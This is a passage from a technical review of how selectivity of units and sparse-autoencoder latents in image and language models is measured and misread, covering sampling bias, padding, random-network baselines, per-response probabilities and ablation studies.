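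Lado and Dobs tested which criterion best identifies the channels that matter for recognising faces by comparing each one with a ranking from lesioning, which disables channels and measures the loss of performance. In the last convolutional layer, the face selectivity index matched the lesioning ranking most closely, with a rank correlation of −0.29. They do not explain the minus sign, but they correlated the ranks from one measure with the raw values of another, so two measures that agree would have a negative correlation if rank 1 went to the most selective channel. This fits their description of the index as the closest match, but even then the agreement is weak, with the ranks sharing only about 8% of their variance.

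Lado and Dobs conclude that the criteria capture comparable information because the channels chosen by each were about equally useful for identifying people, but this test could miss important differences. They report no result for the same number of channels chosen at random, which might have done as well. Telling one person from another is also a different task from telling faces from objects. For example, a channel that responded identically to every face and to nothing else would be perfectly face-selective but would not help identify anyone.

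### Tokens, passages and padding

Researchers working with text must choose whether to score each token or each passage. EleutherAI tested descriptions of latents both ways. In *detection*, a language model uses a description to predict which passages activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the latent.

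The Arabic latent's score can depend on whether it is measured by token or by passage, because the latent usually responds only to the last token of a split character. Token-level scoring counts the character's earlier tokens as misses, but a passage counts as a hit if the latent responds even once.

If a passage's score is the latent's highest activation in it, the score depends on the passage's length. A latent that responds at random to 1% of tokens would be active somewhere in 18% of passages of 20 tokens and in 63% of passages of 100. It would appear selective for whichever class has longer texts.

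Averaging over tokens avoids this problem, but padding can distort the averages. Models process texts in batches, and software adds meaningless *padding* tokens to the shorter texts to make them all the same length. Suppose a unit outputs 5 for every real token and 0 for padding, and one class consists of 20-token messages and the other of 100-token articles, all padded to 100 tokens. If the averages include the padding, they are 1 and 5, and the unit gets a class selectivity index of 0.67 for articles. If they exclude it, both averages are 5 and the index is 0.

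The first token of a text can also distort the score, because many language models produce enormous activations there, largely regardless of what the text is about. If Unit B's activations were averages over 100 tokens and the first token always gave 1,000, its class selectivity index would drop from 0.20 to about 0.07. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, left out padding and then measured how much of the remaining variance lay along a single direction. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B the share was 97%, and it fell to 3% when they also left out the first position. In Qwen2.5 7B it stayed at 99.7%, so that model's huge values were not confined to the first token. Plotting activations by position before computing any means or variances would reveal both cases.

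### Top-and-random sampling

Judging every token in a large collection takes a lot of work, so many studies of language models use *top-and-random sampling*, which draws half the sample from the inputs that activate the unit most and half at random from the whole collection. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones.

Testing a unit on its top-activating images plus a random set inflates the scores of descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a unit responds only to dogs, which appear in 0.2% of images, and that animals of any kind appear in 2%. Over the whole collection, the correlation between the unit's response and the presence of an animal is 0.31. In a sample of 25 top images and 25 random ones, the top images all show dogs. The random images contain no animals in 60% of such samples, and the correlation is then 1. If one random image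 shows an animal other than a dog, the correlation is still 0.96.

Real units show the same effect. In Oikarinen and colleagues' extra labels test, the correlation fell for nearly every unit with uniform sampling, but for only 60% of units with top-and-random sampling. In their matching experiment with known functions, the correlation's score dropped from 0.88 to 0.66.

Weights can correct the imbalance. If the top 0.2% of inputs make up half the sample, each of them should count for 0.002/0.5, or 0.004, and each of the others for about 2. But weights can't make up for cats and horses that a small sample missed. To address this, *Beyond Top Activations* uses a model that takes little compute to estimate how likely each input is to contain the concept, samples more heavily where both this estimate and the activation are high, and then applies the weights.

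EleutherAI instead drew active passages from each tenth of the latent's activation range. Descriptions written from the top examples alone were too narrow and did worse on this wider sample than descriptions written from the whole range.

The random draw of examples can change which latents score best. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored descriptions of about 250 latents repeatedly, changing the text collection or the random draw of examples, and calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between latents. For detection in Pythia-160M, this share was 15% across collections and 18% across draws. The average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on four collections, but the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another no more than chance would predict.

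Some of the variation between collections may be real, since a latent for programming terms should score higher on code than on Wikipedia, but this can't explain the variation between draws from the same collection. Because reliability is low, a top-ten list from a single draw is a poor basis for choosing latents to study, though some latents may still be better than others.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

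A unit can pass all these checks even if its selectivity didn't come from training. Researchers test for this by applying the same index to a network of the same design with random weights. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) did this with AlexNet. It used 200 images each of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, and called a unit face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to every other category (p < 0.001). It treated each position in a feature map as a separate unit.

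Baek and colleagues found about 250 face-selective units among the 43,264 in the last convolutional layer. Chance would produce about 22 even if units only had to respond more to faces than to one other category. The units also responded more to new faces than to other images, so their preference was not an artifact of the pictures used to select them. Their average selectivity, measured with the formula for *d*′, was close to that of neurons recorded in monkeys. A simple classifier that used only these units detected faces almost as well as one that used the whole layer.

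Face-selective units in a trained network are therefore not enough to show that it learned to detect faces. Comparing it with the untrained network gives better evidence. When Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on a standard image collection with a labelled class of faces added, the average selectivity of its face units rose. It fell when they used the standard collection alone, which contains faces but doesn't label them, and when they removed most classes with visible faces. Even when faces had their own label, training reduced the number of face-selective units while improving face detection, so someone who only counted units would have wrongly concluded that detection got worse.

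These results come from comparing faces with only five other categories. When Baek and colleagues tested 1,000 ordinary object classes, untrained networks had selective units for only 39 of them, mostly things with a simple, distinctive shape. An untrained baseline is thus most important for features that are easy to separate from the comparison inputs. Lado and Dobs also found that, from the middle layers onward, their four criteria agreed better with each other in a trained network than in an untrained one, which is a further sign of training.

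#### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the equivalent test on language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder, and the researchers used fuzzing to measure how well the descriptions predicted the latents' activity. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version scored higher in the smallest models.

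The latents in random models are selective, but for simple features. A random network still gives each token its own pattern of activity, which an autoencoder can recover. Heap and colleagues replaced the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input) with new random noise each time a token occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

A measure of how many different tokens activate a latent did separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's total activation across tokens, which is 0 bits if the latent responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. The average rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Bricken and colleagues' evidence for the Arabic latent would therefore need a random baseline to show that training produced the latent,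 because a script's characters are easy to recognise from the tokens alone. A latent that responds to one idea in many different wordings is much harder to explain without training, but high entropy doesn't prove that a latent does this, since a latent that responds to unrelated tokens also has high entropy.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model trained and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. In the most successful version, descriptions of latents scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. But this version was only partly random. Training could move each latent's direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. The direction could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with one learned from the data, while two unrelated directions in a space of this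 size typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

In a stricter version, the random weights that determine which inputs activate each latent stayed fixed, and the autoencoder learned only the thresholds and output directions. Only about 30% of its latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7. But when Korznikov and colleagues searched its tens of thousands of latents for the single best one to identify a concept, such as a profession or a news topic, accuracy averaged 0.65. The best latent of a fully trained autoencoder reached 0.70, and guessing would give 0.50, so a large search over latents with random input weights achieved three quarters of the trained autoencoder's gain over guessing.

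## What a high score does not say about the response to one input

A selectivity index compares two averages taken over a collection of inputs, so it is not enough to predict or interpret the response to any one of them, though people often use it that way. If a unit has an index of 0.92 for monarch butterflies, a particular photograph of a monarch may still fail to activate it, and the unit may be active when no monarch is in the picture. A class can have a high average because every member produces a moderate response, or because a few produce strong responses and the rest produce none.

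### From the score to one input, and back

Both inferences fail badly for unit A. Its index is 0.82, yet a target input has only a 10% chance of activating it (90 of the 100 target inputs leave it at zero). Of the 19 inputs that activate it, 10 belong to the target class, so an input that produces an activation of 10 has a 53% chance of belonging to that class. If the unit is silent, the chance is still 9% (90 of 981 inputs), close to the base rate of 10%.

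For a unit with graded responses, the chance depends on the exact activation *a*. Bayes' rule gives it as

P(feature | *a*) = *p f*₁(*a*) / (*p f*₁(*a*) + (1 − *p*) *f*₀(*a*)),

where *p* is the base rate, and *f*₁(*a*) and *f*₀(*a*) measure how common the activation *a* is among inputs with and without the feature. The ratio *f*₁(*a*)/*f*₀(*a*), called the likelihood ratio, is the strength of the evidence that a single response provides. For Unit B it equals e^(8(*a* − 5)), which gives these chances of the target:

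| Activation of Unit B | Likelihood ratio | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.018 | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| 5 | 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5.5 | 55 | 86% | 36% | 5% |
| 6 | 2,981 | 99.7% | 97% | 75% |

An activation of 5 leaves the probability that the feature is present at its base rate, while an activation of 6 makes the feature almost certain if the base rate is 10%. Most of Unit B's responses are this informative, although its index is only 0.20. The row for 5 is consistent with the unit's precision of 0.83 at a threshold of 5, because precision is an average over every response above the threshold and most of the target inputs lie well above it. A response just above the threshold is therefore much weaker evidence than the precision suggests.

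The index does determine one quantity that bears on single responses, provided the base rate is known. If the unit responds *r* times as strongly to the class as to the rest on average, the class contributes a share

*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

of the unit's total activation. For Unit A this is 53%, the same as the chance of the target given a response, because all its responses are equally strong. For a unit with an index of 0.94 and a class that makes up one input in a thousand, it is only about 3%. In a large image collection, then, even a unit with a very high index can owe nearly all its activity to other classes.

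### Monarch butterflies in AlexNet

The fullest comparison of scores with single responses is the 2020 study by Gale and colleagues. It used AlexNet, a network from 2012 that is now of historical interest. One unit in the first 4,096-unit layer has an index of 0.92 for monarch butterflies. Monarchs account for 59 of the 60 photographs that activate it most, a precision of 0.98, and 95 of the top 100. The unit therefore counts as a monarch detector by the 75% standard that Gale and colleagues took from Zhou and colleagues.

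However, the correctly classified photographs include 1,241 monarchs, so the top 60 contain less than 5% of them. Another 72 monarchs leave the unit at zero. The rest produce activations across the whole range up to the maximum of 95, with an average of 39. Knowing only that a photograph shows a monarch is therefore not enough to predict the unit's activation with any confidence. By the formula above, monarchs also contribute only about 4% of the unit's total activation.

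The best hidden unit reached only 0.08 on the strictest score, recall at perfect precision. This was another monarch unit, with an index of 0.90 and a top-60 precision of 0.97. At least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the monarch photographs did.

The scores also correlate only weakly with one another. Across the units that Gale and colleagues tested, the class selectivity index had a correlation of 0.38 with precision among the top images, 0.14 with maximum informedness and 0.09 with recall at 95% precision. Ranking units by the index would therefore show almost nothing about which ones detect a useful share of the images in their class.

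Precision and the class selectivity index correctly measure what their formulas define, but it is misleading to infer "this unit responds to monarchs" from "59 of the top 60 are monarchs". A conference version of the study, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, describes the two measures themselves as misleading.

#### How many responses were false alarms

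The study's most striking figure needs correcting. The highest informedness of any unit was 0.91, again for monarchs, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above that unit's threshold showed something else. They report the same percentage for the unit with 59 monarchs in its top 60, whose informedness was 0.82, and a false alarm rate of at least 96% for every unit.

Their methods section defines the false alarm rate as the share of images from other classes that exceed the threshold. Informedness is recall minus this rate, and recall is at most 1, so the rate for the best unit could not be above 9%. The results instead use the share of above-threshold images that come from other classes, which is 1 minus precision.

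A false alarm rate of "over 99%" is impossible even on the second definition. An informedness of 0.91 allows false alarms on at most 9% of the 720,295 other images, or about 64,800, and only if recall is 1. The 1,241 monarchs would then make up 1.9% of the images above the threshold, so the false alarm rate would be about 98%. For the unit with an informedness of 0.82, the 72 monarch images that don't activate the unit limit recall to 0.94, and the highest possible rate is about 98.7%.

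The small difference between 98% and 99% matters less than the reason both are so high, which is that only one photograph in 580 is a monarch. If half were monarchs, about 8% of the unit's responses at the same threshold would be false alarms. Informedness also doesn't depend on the base rate. Responding to an extra 1% of the other images lowers it as much as missing an extra 1% of the monarchs, although the first is 7,200 photographs and the second is 12. The threshold that maximizes informedness therefore tends to be far too low for anyone who wants to know what a single response means.

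A trade-off remains after these corrections. At the strict threshold, the unit with 59 monarchs in its top 60 is almost always correct but detects only one monarch in twenty. At the lenient threshold, it detects more than four fifths of the monarchs, but it also selects at least 25,000 other photographs if the reported minimum of 96% is accurate.

### Generated images and bus detectors

Another common way to find out what a unit responds to is to generate images that activate it as strongly as possible. Gale and colleagues had a generator network produce 100 such images for each of 3,299 AlexNet units, adjusting each image in 200 small steps while keeping it realistic. At least five people judged whether the images in each set had an object, animal or place in common.

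| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units where at least 80% said yes | Of these, people's name matched the top image | Of these, people's name matched the class with the highest index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 22% | 4% | 34% | 0% |
| First fully connected layer | 21% | 3% | 23% | 19% |
| Output layer | 71% | 59% | 95% | 95% |

Everyone saw dogs in the image generated for one convolutional unit, and the photograph that activated the unit most was of a retriever. But the class with the highest index was "monitor", as in a computer screen. A generated image shows what produces an extreme activation, while the index describes averages that depend mostly on ordinary activations, so there is no reason to expect them to agree.

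The low figures for hidden layers are weaker evidence than they look. The 0% figure comes from about 11 units. People also failed to agree on an object for two fifths of the output units, even though training had assigned each of those units to a known class, so the method misses a good deal of real selectivity. People were also instructed to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

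Gale and colleagues then examined 49 units from two newer networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. They used 100,000 photographs, of which 300 showed school buses, trolleybuses or minibuses. For every unit, fewer than 60 of the top 100 photographs showed buses, and for several, none did. They conclude that the label is unjustified.

Two units with the same index can differ greatly in what we can infer about an input from their response or silence. One of the VGG-16 units has an index of 0.82, the same as Unit A. It is active for 99% of the buses and 49% of the other photographs. If we know only that it is active, the chance that the photograph shows a bus is 0.6%, twice the base rate of 0.3%. If its activation is among the 100 highest, the chance is 53%. If it is silent, the chance falls to about 0.006%, which all but rules out a bus, whereas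 we can infer almost nothing from silence in Unit A.

A precision of 0.53 is also high relative to the base rate, since buses are nearly 180 times as common in this unit's top 100 as in the whole collection. The unit is a poor bus detector, but it is strongly selective for something that buses have.

### Selective for a part

One objection to the AlexNet results is that the researchers tested the units for the wrong features. A unit may detect a part or a texture very well while its scores for any whole object stay low. Gale and colleagues partly accept this, writing that some units respond strongly to unknown features that are weakly correlated with an object category.

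Suppose a unit detects a pattern of orange patches with black borders and never makes a mistake. If the pattern appears in 95% of monarch photographs and 4% of the others, the unit's informedness for monarchs is 0.91, the best value found in AlexNet. About 96% of the photographs that activate the unit do not show monarchs, which is also the lowest false alarm rate found in that network. A perfect texture detector would therefore produce the figures that seem to count against selectivity.

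The reply is easy to abuse because someone can always suppose that the images that activate a unit share an unnamed feature. To make the reply testable, a researcher has to name the feature, predict which new images will activate the unit, and check the prediction.

Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, ran a test of this kind in two areas of macaque cortex where cells respond more to bodies than to objects on average. Each recording site picked up several nearby cells at once. For each site, they trained a model that used features from an image classifier to predict the response to pictures of a monkey in many poses. The training data included no responses to objects. They then used the model to choose, from 6,857 pictures of objects, the ones predicted to activate the site most and least, and showed these to the animals.

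The predictions correlated significantly with the real responses to objects at 94% of sites in one area and 95% in the other. Some objects must therefore contain the same features that drive these sites when the picture shows a body. In the examples Lappe and colleagues displayed, the features shared by an object and a body were mostly parts: a limb, a tail, a head or a torso. Long, thin objects activated sites that responded to arms and shoulders, and compact objects activated sites that preferred crouching poses.

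Most of the displayed objects produced a stronger response than the average body did. Inferring "body" from a strong response at such a site would therefore be wrong for these pictures, even though the site is body-selective by any comparison of averages. Because the researchers picked objects for their strong responses, the examples prove that such objects exist but not that they are common. Some of the strongly activating objects shared no visible feature with any body, so shared parts do not explain every strong response.

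Researchers still dispute whether parts explain category preferences in general. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* describes a central debate over whether this region has special mechanisms for particular categories or processes all objects in the same way. A high face or body selectivity index is compatible with either view.

### Weak and strong activations

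Sparse autoencoder latents are usually more specific than neurons, but what a response means still depends on its strength. For the Arabic latent of Bricken and colleagues, the text is Arabic in 25% of weak activations and 98% of strong ones, against a base rate of 0.13%. These shares correspond to likelihood ratios of about 260 and 38,000. Even a weak response is strong evidence of Arabic, but the chance of Arabic is still only 25% because the script is so rare.

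These ratios also give rough estimates for other collections of text. If Arabic made up a tenth of a collection, text that barely activated the latent would have a 97% chance of being Arabic. If Arabic were ten times rarer than in the original data, that chance would be 3%, rising to 83% for text that produced an activation above 5. These estimates assume that the latent responds to each kind of text as before, which may not hold if the new collection has, say, more Hebrew or Persian.

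In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found the same decline in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Most of their latents had no simple test like a range of characters, so they chose four with clear themes and asked another Claude model to rate how well about 1,000 activating texts per latent matched its description. The texts that activated each latent strongly all matched well, but weaker activations often came from related things. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks, and one for transit infrastructure was weakly active for assembly instructions about which holes to put parts through.

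Templeton and colleagues give several possible reasons. The strength of an activation might represent the model's confidence that something is present, or how typical an example is. The autoencoder might not separate features cleanly, or other features might interfere. The description could also be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low activations. A weak response would mean "possibly the bridge" if strength represents confidence, but "something like the bridge" if it represents typicality.

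Counting only strong responses makes conclusions about the inputs that produce them more reliable, but it misses many inputs that contain the feature. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* for concept vectors, which are directions in a network's activation space that researchers associate with a concept. Projecting the activation for a token or image patch onto the direction gives one number, like a unit's response. In the layers that best separated a concept's tokens from unrelated ones, only about 40% of the concept's tokens scored above the level that 2% of unrelated tokens exceeded.

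A score above that level has a likelihood ratio of about 20. If one token in a hundred belongs to the concept, a high-scoring token therefore has only a 17% chance of belonging to it. Goldberg and colleagues also point out that most images containing a concept have at least one patch above the level. That is weak evidence by itself, because an image of 500 unrelated patches would have ten above it on average. But they then tuned a threshold for each concept and tested it on whole images and texts. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, this method detected concepts with an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging over all patches. Detection got worse when they lowered the threshold to include more than the top 5% to 10% of the concept's own scores.

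### How often a latent misses its feature

These specificity checks all start from inputs that activate the unit, so they cannot detect inputs that contain the feature but don't activate the unit. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure because it requires an unbiased set of texts that contain the feature. As a basic check, they gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent was the most active each time.

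In July 2024, an update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reported a harder test of the other three latents. The researchers had a language model rate ordinary snippets of text for relevance to each latent's theme and kept those rated 9 or 10. The latents did not respond to most of these snippets. For example, the brain science latent did not respond to a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing back, and the tourist attractions latent did not respond to a description of Angkor Wat.

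These latents were still among the 10% of the autoencoder's latents most sensitive to their themes, and where they did not respond, other latents often did, including one that was active near the word "brain". The researchers conclude that one latent's sensitivity is a poor guide to how well the whole autoencoder captures a concept. But reading the complete list of active latents is not a simple solution. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made controlled changes to the meaning of texts and found that the set of active latents did not change in step with the meaning as people see it.

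The misses may also have occurred because the descriptions were too broad. A latent that responds to people recommending books about the brain need not respond to a paper on nerve fibres. Tian and colleagues designed their test to avoid this problem by imitating the activating texts directly, without writing a description. Sensitivity is then the probability that a latent is active on a new text, given that the text resembles those that activate it, rather than recall for a named concept. A latent that responds to only one kind of harmful request could therefore have a sensitivity of 1 and miss most harmful requests.

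Even by this more forgiving measure, wider autoencoders did worse. In a family of 29 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 with about a million. The trend was the same for seven autoencoder designs on two language models. The true decline may be steeper, because the filtering may have favoured simpler latents, and it removed 51% of all latents from the narrowest autoencoders and 79% from the widest.

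Feature absorption may explain part of the decline. Training rewards an autoencoder for activating few latents, so if it has one latent for mathematics and another for algebra, it can activate one fewer by leaving the mathematics latent inactive on algebra. A wider autoencoder has more specialised latents that can take over from general ones. The mathematics latent then has gaps that its list of top examples would never show. Other common measures don't reveal these gaps either. Sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with how well a description predicted a latent's activity, and almost none with how often the latent was active.

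*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* casts doubt on width as the cause. It tests autoencoders that keep only the *k* largest latents for each input, checking whether a latent active on a text stays active when the text is paraphrased. With GPT-2, the average sensitivity of rare latents (active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs) fell from 0.65 to 0.50 as *k* rose from 32 to 128, while quadrupling the width made almost no difference.

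Tian and colleagues found the opposite effect of *k*. At a given width, autoencoders with more active latents were slightly more sensitive. The two studies start from different responses, which may explain the disagreement. Ten of the fifteen texts that Tian and colleagues imitated for each latent were its strongest examples. The paraphrase study counts every text on which a latent is active, and a larger *k* includes more latents that are just above the cutoff. In that study, latents closest to the cutoff became inactive after a paraphrase in 94% of cases, and those furthest above it in 0.6%. One latent ranked 128th, the lowest rank allowed to be active, and became inactive when a paraphrase that kept the meaning moved it to 155th.

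Tian and colleagues also found the decline when they compared autoencoders with about 80 active latents each, so the number of active latents does not explain it. They also compared much wider autoencoders than the GPT-2 experiment, which stopped at 12,288 latents. Both effects may be real. If a latent is normally only weakly active on a certain kind of input, its absence on one such input means little.

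### What to report with a score

To judge one response, a reader needs the distributions of activations for inputs with the feature and for inputs without it, plotted on the same axis. Zeros should have their own bar with a count, because they can outnumber all other values. Such a plot would show that Unit A's activation is zero for most inputs in its class, and that the activations of AlexNet's monarch unit for monarchs are spread across the whole range from 0 to 95.

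A precision-recall curve shows the precision and recall at every possible threshold, so the conclusion doesn't depend on choosing one, such as the top 60 or the point of maximum informedness. The curve is only meaningful when reported with the base rate.

Units differ in scale, so the same activation can be a strong response in one unit and a weak one in another. Buses produce an average activation of 158 in the VGG-16 unit described above and 41 in the GoogLeNet unit with the highest Network Dissection score for buses among those trained on scenes. Reporting each unit's maximum activation and its typical activation for the feature helps readers judge how strong a new value is for that unit. Bricken and colleagues also weight the distribution by activation to show how much of a unit's total output comes from the feature, and they find that the feature accounts for most of the Arabic latent's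 output.

The most direct way to help readers interpret a single response is to report the chance that the feature is present at each level of activation, as in the table for Unit B. Researchers can estimate this chance by dividing the activation range into intervals and checking the same number of inputs from each. If 49 of the 50 inputs from an interval have the feature, the estimate is 98%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 89% to almost 100%. If researchers also report the likelihood ratios, readers can adjust the chances to the base rate of their own data.

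If a feature is rare, 50 inputs from the interval at zero activation will probably contain no example of it, whether the unit misses 1% of cases or 90%. To estimate the miss rate, researchers have to use something other than the unit, such as character codes, human labels or generated text, to collect inputs with the feature, and then count how many produce zero activation.

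## Whether selective units matter to what the network does

A unit could detect monarch butterflies perfectly and still have no effect on the network's answers, because later layers might not use its output. Selectivity is about what drives a unit, and importance is about what the unit drives. For small changes, a simple product connects the two. Suppose that replacing one input with another changes a unit's activation by Δ*a*, and let *y* be one of the network's outputs, such as its score for "monarch". The change in *y* that passes through this unit is approximately

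Δ*a* × ∂*y*/∂*a*,

where the second factor is how fast *y* rises with the activation while the rest of the layer stays fixed. A selectivity index is computed from activations alone, so it can reflect the first factor but not the second. If a unit's activation rises by 8 for monarchs and the second factor is 0, the unit contributes nothing. Another unit whose activation rises by only 0.5 adds 2 to the score if the second factor is 4.

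The standard test of importance is *ablation*. A researcher fixes a unit's activation, usually at zero, runs the network on test inputs and records how much worse it performs. Repeating this for every unit shows whether ablating the selective ones lowers performance more than ablating the others.

### Two ablation studies from 2018

Morcos and colleagues ran this test on three image networks: a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for ten classes of small photographs (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network for the thousand classes of ImageNet. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than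 removing unselective ones. Mutual information was no better at predicting the damage.

The correlation of −0.428 pools all layers, and depth accounts for some of it. Selectivity rose with depth while the damage from ablation fell, so pooling would give a negative correlation even if the two were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, they found a negative relation mainly in the early layers and none in the later ones.

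They also found that networks trained with batch normalisation, whose units had lower class selectivity and higher mutual information, kept more of their accuracy as units were removed. From all these results, they suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful. But batch normalisation changes many things about training, so the comparison can't show that lower selectivity made the networks more robust to losing units.

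Some of the researchers behind Network Dissection disputed the conclusion in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018). They measured how removing a unit affected accuracy on each class as well as overall. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

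The two sets of results are compatible. When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the class drops:

overall drop = (1/365) × (sum of the 365 class drops).

The loss of 23 points on youth hostels therefore lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. If removing a unit lowered accuracy on every class by just 0.2 points, it would reduce overall accuracy as much as removing the bed unit does, although nobody would notice the effect on any one class. Ranking units by the drop in overall accuracy therefore favours those with small effects on many classes. Zhou and colleagues found that, in the same network, the more class-selective a unit was, the less its removal reduced overall accuracy and the more it reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class.

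Averaging across classes explains less in a network with ten classes, where a loss of 23 points on one class would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points unless accuracy on other classes rose. In the CIFAR-10 network, other units probably carried much of the same information.

Picking the worst-hit class also inflates the damage by chance, just as picking the best class inflates a selectivity score. Suppose an ablation changes 4% of the answers at random, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. With 200 test images per class, as in Places, the worst-hit of 365 classes would lose about 4 percentage points of accuracy. With the 50 images per class that Zhou and colleagues had for ImageNet, the worst-hit of 1,000 classes would lose about 9. The drops from ablating the bed and waterfall units are well above these levels, but a drop of 10 points on ImageNet might be mostly due to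 chance.

Zhou and colleagues used a control that addresses most of this problem. They rotated a layer's activations at random, removed one of the resulting directions and rotated back. Removing a single unit reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did, but the two differed very little in their effect on overall accuracy.

The class that depends most on a unit is often different from the class the unit prefers. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class would be hurt most by removing a unit, based on the unit's selectivity for all 365 classes. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right only 38% of the time, though this was far better than guessing. A unit for wheels, for example, may matter most to a class that can't be recognised without wheels, even if another class activates it more.

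*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units mattered for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some for none.

### Training for and against selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos set out to avoid two weaknesses of ablation. First, if five units carry the same information, removing any one of them does little harm, so the information looks unimportant. Second, the rest of the network adapts to a unit during training, so the damage from removing it shows how much the trained network relies on that unit, not whether the network needed to learn such a unit.

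They instead trained networks with the selectivity term in the objective, where a negative *α* penalises selectivity. A network trained this way can learn another solution. They trained 20 networks for each setting, and the table shows how far they could lower selectivity and how much this hurt performance.

| Network | Images | Reduction in mean class selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
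| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold (0.35 to 0.22) | +2 points |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold (0.35 to 0.12) | none |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | none |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | about 20-fold | about −2 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | about −1 point |

Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, was highest at *α* = −1 and began to fall when mean selectivity dropped below about 0.10.

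On Tiny ImageNet, raising selectivity lowered accuracy at every positive value of *α* that Leavitt and Morcos tried, to about 25% at *α* = 5. Penalizing selectivity with the same strength improved accuracy over much of the range, so the loss probably didn't come only from adding a second training goal, which often interferes with the main one.

These experiments are good evidence that image classifiers don't need strongly class-selective units, but much weaker evidence about whether they need feature-selective units. A perfect detector of some texture that is equally common in every class has a class selectivity of 0, so the penalty does not affect it. Leavitt and Morcos cite 2018 work by Ukita in which removing units selective for edge orientation did more harm than removing units that were not.

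Class information could also move out of single units and into combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. First, they used canonical correlation analysis, which ignores any reversible linear mixing of a layer's units, to compare networks. If the penalty had only remixed the units, a penalised network would have been as similar to an ordinary network as to another penalised one, but it was less similar to the ordinary network. Second, they searched each layer for the mixture of units with the highest class selectivity, and this maximum fell as the penalty grew stronger.

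So the penalty removed some selectivity rather than only shifting it from single units to other directions. Yet the most selective mixtures of units were always more selective than the individual units, and in the last two convolutional layers their selectivity hardly changed with the penalty. This is to be expected, since the output layer can tell the classes apart only if its input distinguishes them. A network can evidently do without class-aligned units while keeping class-aligned directions near its output.

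A network could also lower the index without making its units less selective, by raising their constant terms. Adding 20 to all of Unit B's activations, for example, would cut its score from 0.20 to 0.04. Leavitt and Morcos saw a similar drop in selectivity with a second, non-differentiable metric, so raised constant terms are probably not the main explanation for the drop. Reporting *d*′ or AUC for the penalised units would show how much of the drop was real.

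Selectivity might also affect more than accuracy on clean test images. In their follow-up, Leavitt and Morcos tested the same kinds of network on damaged images. Networks with lower class selectivity coped better with natural corruptions such as noise and blur, by up to 4 points on Tiny ImageNet. However, they did worse against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the pixels computed to mislead a particular network, and their outputs were generally more sensitive to small changes in the input. Whether a designer would want class-selective units may therefore depend on whether natural corruptions or adversarial attacks are the greater worry.

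### Removing selective units from language models

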